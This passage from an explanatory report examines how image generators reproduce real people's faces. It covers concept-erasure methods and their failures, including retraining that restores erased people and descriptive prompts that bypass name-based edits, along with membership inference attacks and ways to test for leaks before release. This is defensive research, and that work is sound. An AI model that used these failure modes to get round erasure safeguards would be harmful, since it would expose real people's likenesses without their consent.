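where a is the share of the photo left in the noisy image, γ is the overlap, from 0 to 1, and v is how much the new photos vary along the cleared directions. With a = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the minimum change is about 0.06 if v is 1 and 0.33 if v is 0.1. An overlap of 1% can thus matter a good deal when the new photos contain little variation that would hold those directions in place. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the same formula describes real, nonlinear networks.

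The experiments always used new pictures from the same broad category as the erased concept, so they don't show how large the risk is with unrelated pictures, such as a furniture shop's. New portraits of celebrities probably have more in common with the erased celebrities than pictures of sofas would.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that an erased object can reappear when nobody asks for it. They erased cars and several other things from a model, trained it on different objects, and then asked for an airplane, but the model drew a car. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all had this problem in at least one object test, even though UCE had looked stable with celebrities. The researchers don't report the same measurement for people. If faces behave this way, an erased singer could reappear when a user asks for somebody else, and a developer who rechecked only her name would miss it.

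Further training on the erased concept is a harsher test. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that light retraining restored high-quality images of objects that ESD or UCE had removed. The method introduced in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) kept Van Gogh's style out of 99% of pictures before deliberate retraining, but out of none afterward. An older method, AdvUnlearn, fell only from 92% to 72.5%. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes part of the difference between methods to which weights they edit. ESD-u changes the same weights that ordinary further training changes, so its edits are easier to reverse than ESD-x's.

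A company that runs its own service can repeat its tests after every update. It can't test the copies that people download and train at home, and those people may not know that anyone was erased from the model.

### Prompts without the name

Few studies erase a person by name and then leave the name out of the prompt. The most direct test is in *RealEra*, which covered five celebrities, with one description for each. Two of the descriptions are useless as tests, because the original model hardly ever drew Mariah Carey or Leonardo DiCaprio from them. The other three were "A still of Ethan Hunt in Mission Impossible" for Tom Cruise, "The founder of SpaceX and OpenAI" for Elon Musk, and a still of Katniss Everdeen in *The Hunger Games* for Jennifer Lawrence. The last column shows how often the detector still recognized celebrities the edit should have left alone, averaged over all five erasures:

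| Method | Cruise | Musk | Lawrence | Other celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.7% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 97.4% |
| Concept ablation | 5.0% | 0% | 48.2% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 5.1% | 0% | 26.0% | 96.5% |
| RealEra | 5.1% | 0% | 11.6% | 91.3% |
| ESD | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.4% |

Editing a model's response to a name can therefore also stop it from producing the person from a description, probably because the text vectors for "Katniss Everdeen" and "Jennifer Lawrence" lie close together. But the methods that did this most completely also did more damage to the model's pictures of other people. MACE preserved the model's ability to produce nearly everyone else, but Lawrence still appeared in a quarter of the pictures when the prompt described her, compared with only 0.5% when it named her. Some of ESD's zeros may again be due to pictures without a usable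 face.

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested eleven erasure methods on Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel, using prompts that omitted the name but had produced the person in the original model. The score measures how similar the pictures made before and after erasure are, and drops to zero if two automatic checks both find the erased person in the new picture. For Trump, ESD scored 0, SalUn 0.008 and concept ablation 0.017, so he was still in nearly every picture. The other eight methods scored between 0.58 and 0.76 for Trump. The three methods that scored near zero for him scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for Merkel.

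Trump may be unusual because captions for images of him often leave out his name, as the LAION sample that Verma and colleagues checked suggests. An edit that targets the name "Donald Trump" can leave the model able to generate his face from prompts that don't include it.

The good scores call for some caution. Fuchi and Takagi note that safety rules prevented some models from captioning certain concepts as instructed. If the captioning model declined to name a politician, a picture of that politician would count as clean. They also generated only five pictures per prompt.

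Newer work tries to cover more than the bare name. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, point out that "the first Black U.S. president" identifies Barack Obama as well as his name does. They erase a person in many contexts at once, such as waving or shaking hands, and report roughly a 50% improvement in a GPT-based score for celebrities. However, their training prompts still contain the name, so they vary the situation more than the way of referring to the person. *VisualErase* (2026) similarly criticizes methods designed to resist attacks for still depending on prompts or text vectors associated with the erased concept.

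*SHIFT* (2026) offers the best recent sign that an edit to newer types of model can work even when the prompt describes the subject without naming it. It suppressed Snoopy when the prompt said "Charlie Brown's dog" or "the Peanuts dog". The score for resemblance to "Snoopy" fell from about 25 to 17 for both descriptions, and from 28 to 14 for the name itself. A human face would be a harder case, because a cartoon dog has no close lookalikes that the edit must leave intact. *GEM* reports strong results for Flux, but they come from prompts that contain the celebrity's name.

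Researchers do not appear to have published a test in which they erase a singer by name and then use a generic prompt such as "a famous pop-star". The results for descriptions are a poor substitute, because a description such as "Katniss Everdeen" leads to one actor. A method can therefore widen the erased area around the actor's name until it includes the character. "A famous pop-star" is about equally close to hundreds of singers, so an edit wide enough to include that phrase would change the pictures of all of them.

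### Damage to other people

Erasing one face can disturb others that share its features. When *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* tested erasing Bruce Lee, the older method AdaVD changed pictures of Tom Cruise, the only other man, at least roughly twice as much as those of Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway. With four people this could be chance, but it's what one would expect if the damage spreads to similar faces.

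Erasing a concept can also make a model worse at drawing things with closely related names. For each erased concept, Moon and colleagues found the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP's text vectors and asked the model for a photo of each. In the celebrity tests, the original model drew the requested thing 48.2% of the time. After erasure, the rate fell to 42.9% with concept ablation, 37.1% with UCE, 24.1% with MACE and 20.4% with ESD. In a separate example, using ESD to erase the yellow cartoon character Pikachu reduced the share of pictures with recognizable bananas from eight in ten to two in ten.

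*UnHype* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake, in which erasing nudity also partly suppressed "nude" lipstick and the naked mole rat. Erasing a singer whose surname is also an ordinary word, such as Stone or Rose, could cause a similar problem. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found failures on related objects and styles with every method it tested.

People may be no easier to erase from video models than from image models. *EraseSAE* (2026) removed Trump, Obama, Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift from a video model one at a time, and checked whether the other four remained recognizable. It reports that its method thoroughly suppressed the target, while two simpler methods left recognizable features across several frames.

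These tests measure side effects almost entirely on celebrities and common things, so they could miss when a model can no longer depict less familiar people. Those people might not mind, but a teacher or journalist with a good reason to depict them would.

### People on no list

All of these methods need someone to specify whom to remove. *UnHype* uses the common test of 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep, and methods that handle a thousand names would still start with the most famous. Fame predicts fairly well whose name users will type, but it is little help in predicting whose face appears for the prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt", which depends on how often a shop reused one photo.

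The catalog model, who is often unnamed even in her photo's caption, is not on any such list. She could ask to be removed, but she would first have to learn that the image generator produces her face, probably by seeing it on a poster or in an advertisement.

Making the list longer doesn't solve this, because a developer could erase the 10,000 best-known people in the training data without changing any shop templates.

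### Is imperfect erasure good enough?

Erasure methods have made real progress. *TEA* reports about the same resistance to deliberate recovery as two other methods that edit the text encoder, while keeping more of the other celebrities intact. Ordinary further training brought back almost none of the people UCE had erased. A service that uses erasure can also check the finished pictures with an output classifier.

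Erasure combined with a classifier can work well for a listed celebrity. MACE left about 4.3% of erased celebrities recognizable when the prompt used their names. If a classifier missed one in ten of those pictures, only 0.43% would reach a user. For the description of Lawrence, where the rate after erasure was 26%, the same calculation gives 2.6%. Both figures assume that the two safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, because a distorted or half-hidden face may get past both for the same reason. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also switch the classifier off, which returns the rates to 4.3% and 26%.

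The numbers therefore support the defenders for famous people on a service that its operator controls, especially when users type a name. When users type a description instead, the supporting evidence covers only a handful of celebrities and mostly older image models. No evidence supports the defenders for the catalog model. She is on neither list, so if her face appears in 5% of the pictures for some phrase, it will still appear in 5% after both safeguards are applied.

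## How can a developer test for this before release?

A developer has to discover that the model produces a face before they can erase or block it. No standard procedure seems to exist for this, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately, and a developer could combine them into one test.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts should resemble what ordinary users might type, without specifying who appears in the picture. Roles such as "a famous pop-star" are obvious candidates, but occupations ("a nurse at work"), products ("Unisex T-Shirt") and news-like scenes ("an anchor reports on the election") can also lead to real people. Near-empty prompts, such as "portrait" or "a person", show which faces the model generates with almost no guidance. Each prompt needs several wordings, because different phrases can lead to the same shop photo.

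A developer should report results for descriptive prompts like "the president of France" separately, because a rate that combined them with the T-shirt prompts would be hard to interpret.

Unlike outside researchers, the developer has the training captions. For each common phrase, it could group the faces in the matching photos and count how many show the same person. If one person appears in a third of the photos captioned "Unisex T-Shirt", that phrase should be in the test.

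The developer should run each prompt through the model alone and then through the complete service, with prompt rewriting, web search and filters. If a real face appears only when the model runs alone, the safeguards are probably working, but people who download the model won't have them.

### Generating pictures and comparing faces

A developer needs many pictures per prompt to notice that a face keeps coming back. If a face appears in 5% of the pictures for a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least twice is 1.4% in a set of four and 96% in a set of 100.

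Generating 100 pictures for each of 500 prompts makes 50,000 pictures. Alper and colleagues needed at most a few minutes to make and analyze four pictures on a single graphics card, even with the largest model they tested. At three minutes per four pictures, 50,000 would take 625 hours on one card, a tiny fraction of the computing time needed to train a model like Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Software then has to find the faces and compute an embedding for each. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) used RetinaFace to detect faces, with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and ArcFace to compute the embeddings. In the software Alper and colleagues used, a failed detection produced a black image, and four black images would have looked like a perfectly consistent face. They therefore excluded any name with even one failed detection. A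 developer should also report how many pictures failed, since a person may still be recognizable in them.

The next step is to compare the faces with a gallery of public figures, using held-out people to estimate how many matches arise by chance. Using several recognition networks is better than using one, but the developer still needs that estimate. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues averaged the scores of five networks, 19.7% of CemiFace's synthetic faces still matched people in the unrelated CelebA collection at a fixed threshold.

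The developer should also compare the generated faces with one another, which doesn't require a gallery. With one face per picture, 50,000 pictures give about 1.25 billion pairs. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, roughly 1,250 pairs of unrelated faces would match, so it makes sense to look for groups of many similar faces instead of single pairs.

These comparisons have to cover different pictures and prompts, because a face can recur across the set without appearing twice in any one picture. Borse and colleagues found this when they trained a model called Krea to stop repeating faces within a picture. The share of pictures in which everyone looked different rose from 45.8% to 78.6%, but the variety of faces across the whole set hardly changed because the duplicates now appeared in separate pictures.

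Face comparisons can miss a copied shop photo if the face is distorted, so the developer can also mask the requested product and compare the rest of the picture, as Yarkoni and colleagues did.

### Tracing a recurring face

A recurring face may belong to a real person or be the model's invention. To find out which, the developer can search the training data for the photos closest to each group of generated pictures, comparing both faces and whole images. If the nearest photos all show one woman with the same haircut and pose as the generated pictures, the model has probably learned her face. If they show many different people, none a closer match than people who weren't in the training data, the model more likely invented the face.

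The developer should also run this search on faces that appear only once. Some copied shop photos appeared in only one picture, so a search for repeats could not have found them.

People then need to review the strongest matches without knowing whether each pair comes from the training data or from held-out people. Alper and colleagues collected nine ratings for each pair in their study of celebrity likenesses. To catch careless raters, they included two real photos of the same person and discarded the answers of anyone who rated that pair below 4 out of 5. They also asked whether the rater recognized the celebrity, which would be useful here because someone who knows a singer's face may notice a likeness that a stranger misses.

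### What a clean result rules out

If a model leaks someone's identity in a share p of its pictures, the chance that n independent pictures contain no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate for which this chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 pictures without a leak, the true rate could therefore still be about 0.6%. A service that made ten million pictures a day from similar prompts could show real people in up to 60,000 of them. To bring the limit down to ten pictures a day, the developer would need three million clean pictures.

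This assumes that the test catches every leak. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit after 500 clean pictures rises to about 1%, or 100,000 pictures a day.

It also assumes that the pictures are independent, but 100 pictures from the same prompt are not. Suppose that 1% of prompts always produce a real person and the rest never do. A test with five prompts and 100 pictures each has a 95% chance of missing all the bad prompts. A test with 500 prompts and one picture each has less than a 1% chance of missing them all, but it can't show whether a face recurs when the same prompt is repeated. A sensible compromise is to start with a few pictures from each of thousands of prompts, then generate at least 100 more for every suspicious prompt and for a random sample of the others.

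If the test finds leaks, the report should give a range as well as a rate. For example, four leaks in 10,000 independent pictures are compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 0.1%. The report should also give the highest leak rate for any single prompt, which an average can hide.

### A test that needs no reference photos

NAMESAKES, the dataset and method from Alper and colleagues, tests whether a model has learned the face that goes with a name. The test doesn't use a photo of the person. If the model has learned the face, the name should produce much the same face every time, and other names shouldn't produce it.

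One study started from about 190,000 people in the English Wikipedia and measured fame by the logarithm of each page's views. It sampled evenly across levels of fame, because a random sample would have contained few very famous people. After entries without a freely licensed photo showing a usable face were removed, 1,269 people remained.

Software also altered each person's name by replacing each part with the most similar one it could find that had the same first letter, so "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes". None of the altered names belonged to anyone in the list of 190,000, so the models were unlikely to have learned a face for them.

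Alper and colleagues made four pictures for each real and altered name with each of four models, using the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. Their first score, dispersion, measures how much the faces differ from one another:

δ = (1/k) × Σ |eᵢ − ē|²

Here k is the number of pictures, eᵢ is the embedding of one face and ē is the average of all k embeddings. Because each embedding has a length of 1, the formula can also be written as

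δ = ((k − 1) / k) × (1 − s)

where s is the average similarity between two of the faces. Four faces with an average similarity of 0.8 have a dispersion of 0.15, and four with a similarity of 0.2 have a dispersion of 0.6. For the altered names, the average on SDXL-Base, the standard version of Stable Diffusion XL, was 0.58. That corresponds to a similarity of about 0.23, so even faces for an invented name resemble one another somewhat.

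The other score, centroid similarity, compares a name with all the others:

s_cen = max (ê · ê′)

where ê is the name's average embedding, rescaled to a length of 1, and ê′ is the same for another name. The score is the similarity to the closest other name. An unfamiliar name should score high, because the model tends to give it a generic face that it also gives to similar names.

The real photos came in only afterward, to check whether the two scores had predicted how closely each generated face resembled the person:

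| Model | Variation in likeness explained (R²) | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the least famous tenth of the names, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56. Weaker results for less famous people aren't necessarily a fault, since a model that never learned someone's face should treat the real name like an invented one. Fame also correlated with likeness to the real photo, at 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model.

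The lower scores for the other models are more of a problem. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are distilled and produce less varied pictures in general, so a consistent face is weaker evidence that the model has learned that person's likeness. Dispersion alone explained 55% of the variation in likeness on SDXL-Base but only 14% on Flux1-Schnell.

The method also worked unevenly across groups. On Flux1-Dev, the two scores together explained 44% of the variation for men but 15% for women. Alper and colleagues think the face recognition network may be partly responsible, since it is used both to compute the scores and to judge the likeness.

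In a test on SDXL-Base where half the names were real and half were altered, the method flagged 73% of the real names, and 83% of the names it flagged were real. It must therefore also have flagged about 15% of the altered names. If a developer ran 10,000 prompts and 100 of them leaked a real person, the same rates would produce 73 correct alarms and nearly 1,500 false ones. The method would still be an easy way to choose prompts for closer inspection, but Alper and colleagues advise against treating it as conclusive for any single name.

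### From names to generic prompts

NAMESAKES has been tested only on names. Before relying on it for prompts like "a famous pop-star" or "Unisex T-Shirt", a developer needs evidence that a consistent face belongs to a real person, and there is good reason to doubt that it does.

Image models often repeat faces when nobody has asked for a particular person. Borse and colleagues used 1,200 prompts for groups of two to seven people and divided the number of different faces by the number of people requested. The result was 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, 50.5% for Flux-Dev, 42.7% for Google's Nano Banana and 16.2% for HiDream. Pictures that leave people out also lower these scores, so the scores overstate the repetition somewhat. Borse and colleagues didn't check whether any repeated faces belonged to real people. After they trained Flux-Dev to vary its faces, its score rose to 98.3%, which suggests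 that much of the repetition is a general tendency of the model.

Repetition may also depend on who is in the picture. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that, in all three models it tested, pictures classified as showing Black people were more similar to one another than those of other groups. A single dispersion threshold could therefore produce more false alarms for prompts that tend to show Black people, so the developer would need a separate baseline for each group.

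Centroid similarity may even be misleading, because it treats a face that appears for many names as generic. If "Unisex T-Shirt", "Graphic T-Shirt Dress" and "Essential T-Shirt" all lead to the same shop model, her face will appear for many prompts because the image generator learned it.

Dispersion can also fail to reveal a face that appears only some of the time. If 20 of 100 pictures show the same woman, and similarity is 0.6 between pictures of her and 0.2 between all other pairs, dispersion falls only from 0.79 to 0.78. Software that groups similar faces would be much more likely to find her.

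A developer could use its own training data to validate the method for generic prompts. It would measure dispersion for a large set of these prompts, search for the source photos to establish which prompts reproduce a real person, and check whether the scores predict this on prompts it hadn't used to set the threshold. It could also create a known case by training a test model on thousands of shop photos of one consenting person, with captions that never mention the person's name. If the method couldn't find that person, it would be unlikely to find someone the developer didn't know about.

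### What membership tests add

A membership test estimates whether a particular photo or person was in a model's training data. A developer can often check the training data directly, so these tests are most useful to outsiders and to companies that build on someone else's model. They show less than a leakage test does, because a model can learn from a photo without reproducing the person in it.

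*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model's training data included a person, rather than a particular photo. CLIP, which processes the text in Stable Diffusion 1.4, can also score how well a caption fits a picture. The researchers gave it up to 30 photos of an actor and 1,000 names, including the actor's, with 21 ways of phrasing the caption. For each phrasing, CLIP picked the best-fitting name for every photo, and its most frequent choice counted as its answer. If the answer was right for at least one phrasing, they concluded that the training data had included the person.

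CLIP models trained on LAION-400M identified at least 69% of the people who were in the data, all of whom appeared fewer than 300 times among 400 million images. The test produced no false alarms, but it included only eight people who weren't in the data. By the same reasoning as for clean pictures, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 31%.

Better evidence comes from a more controlled experiment, in which Hintersdorf and colleagues trained CLIP models on 2.8 million images plus captioned photos of 100 people, and used another 100 people for comparison. When the training data included 75 photos of each added person, the test identified more than 95% of them, with a false alarm rate below 1.8%. It identified about two-thirds with ten photos per person and about a quarter with one.

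These results show that CLIP can connect a name with a face after seeing very few pictures, but not that an image generator using CLIP can draw the face, which seems to take hundreds of pictures. The test also depends on names, so it can't detect someone who models clothes in a catalog if the captions mention only the shirt.

Tests on image generators usually measure how accurately the model removes noise from a photo, because it should do better with photos it trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Text-to-image Generation Models* (2022), Wu, Yu and colleagues instead measured how similar a photo was to a picture generated from its caption, and reached 98% accuracy on faces. However, the faces used in training came from the LAION collection, while those not used in training came from MS-COCO. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023)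 warned that a test can succeed under such conditions just by telling the two collections apart.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, showed how much the choice of comparison photos matters. At a false alarm rate of 1%, three noise-based tests found 21% to 31% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's training photos when the comparison photos came from MS-COCO, but less than 2%, hardly better than guessing, when they were comparable photos from LAION. A classifier that did not use the model at all had separated LAION from MS-COCO better than any of the three tests. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) likewise reports that existing methods failed completely on the original Stable Diffusion.

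Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, report 92% success at detecting whether a person was in the training data by covering parts of the face and measuring how consistently the model restores them. But they tested the method only on models trained on small face collections, and it requires full access to the model.

A company that trains an existing model further has a better option. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, compare the model's error on a photo before and after the new training:

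score = log(error after) − log(error before)

Some photos are easier for the model than others, and the subtraction removes most of that difference. A photo whose error falls from 0.040 to 0.036 scores about −0.105, as does a harder photo whose error falls from 0.20 to 0.18. On three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had received further training, this score identified 96.6% to 99.8% of the new training photos at a false alarm rate of 1%. When there was no earlier version to compare against, the best method tested identified 62.3% on one dataset of small pictures and only about 10% to 12% on two others.

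A fashion company could use the comparison to see which catalog photos its model had learned most strongly, then generate extra pictures from those photos' captions. An outsider with only the finished model couldn't do this, and a negative result from the weaker tests wouldn't prove that the model was never trained on someone's photo.

### Private people, closed models and updates

A gallery of public figures doesn't help detect private people, so the developer has to look for recurring faces and search the training data. Both methods can miss someone whose face rarely appears or is too distorted for a recognition network. The developer therefore also needs a reporting channel like the one the European Data Protection Board suggests.

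Outside researchers testing a closed model can't search its training data, and the service may rewrite their prompts or filter out some results. They can still generate many pictures, look for recurring faces and try to find the source with an image search. A recurring face would be good evidence of a problem, but without a source photo they couldn't show that it belonged to a real person.

Any update to the model or its safeguards can change the results, and further training can bring back a face the developer had erased. Repeating the test with the same prompts and random seeds makes changes easier to notice. Some prompts should be kept secret from the team that trains the model, since the team might otherwise fix those phrases and miss similar ones. The gallery also needs updating, since someone unknown at release may be famous a year later.

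### The cost of collecting faces

To find out whether a model exposes people's faces, a developer has to collect and analyze faces, which creates a privacy risk of its own. Someone who stole the collected faces could use them to identify people in other photos.

The law may limit such a collection even if its purpose is to protect people. The GDPR's limits on biometric data apply here too, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of a person's face geometry. Hintersdorf and colleagues recall that regulators fined Clearview AI for collecting face photos from the web to train its recognition system. A developer's test, though its purpose is much better, may use the same technique on photos of people who never agreed to it.

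A gallery of public figures is easier to justify than one of private people. Alper and colleagues used only freely licensed Wikipedia photos, restricted how others may use the dataset and promised to remove anyone who objects, but the people in it hadn't explicitly agreed to be included. Of the 1,269 people, 938 are white and 757 are men, so a developer who used this gallery would check some groups far more thoroughly than others.

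If a company removes people from the gallery at their request, the gallery check can no longer detect them. The company could let people choose between leaving the gallery and staying in it only so that their faces can be tested for and blocked.

Searching the training data involves many more people, most of whom will never know about it. The developer can reduce the risk by computing embeddings only for photos linked to suspicious prompts, keeping the embeddings on a separate system and deleting them after the review. It should also protect the results, because a list of people whose faces the model can reproduce would help someone make deepfakes of them.

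### Does anyone require such a test?

As of December 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to require a developer to test for likenesses nobody requested. OpenAI's 2023 tests of DALL·E 3 were voluntary. In Europe, a test with generic prompts could help a developer show that its model is anonymous, but the European Data Protection Board's opinion doesn't specifically require one.

China has a more detailed testing regime for generative AI in general. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. Under an earlier technical document with the same title, companies were to assess their services and submit the results when registering them. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the 2025 standard is recommended rather than mandatory, covers 31 categories of risk, and calls for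 at least 2,000 test questions. Even if one category covered likenesses and received an equal share of the questions, it would have only about 65. If none of the 65 resulting pictures showed an unrequested real person, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.6%.

Independent benchmarks don't show how often a harmless prompt returns a real person's face either. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image models, includes many pictures of political figures and suggests research on protecting people's portraits as one use, but it tests only risky prompts.

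### Which check finds which leak

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery of public figures | Famous people, including in new scenes | Private people and anyone else not in the gallery |
| Recurring faces | Famous or private people who appear often | Rare leaks; it can't tell a real face from an invented one |
| Recurring pictures with the product masked | Shop templates, even with a distorted face | Known people in new scenes |
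| Closest training photos | Near-copies, templates and private people, even if they appear once | Blends and badly distorted faces |
| NAMESAKES | Names whose faces the model has learned | Leaks from generic prompts, unless further tests show that it works for them |
| Name test on CLIP | People whose names CLIP connects with their photos | People whose captions don't name them |
| Comparison with an earlier version of the model | Photos the model learned in its latest training | Photos it had already learned |
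| Human review | Matching tattoos, clothes, poses and settings | Likenesses for which reviewers have no photo to compare |
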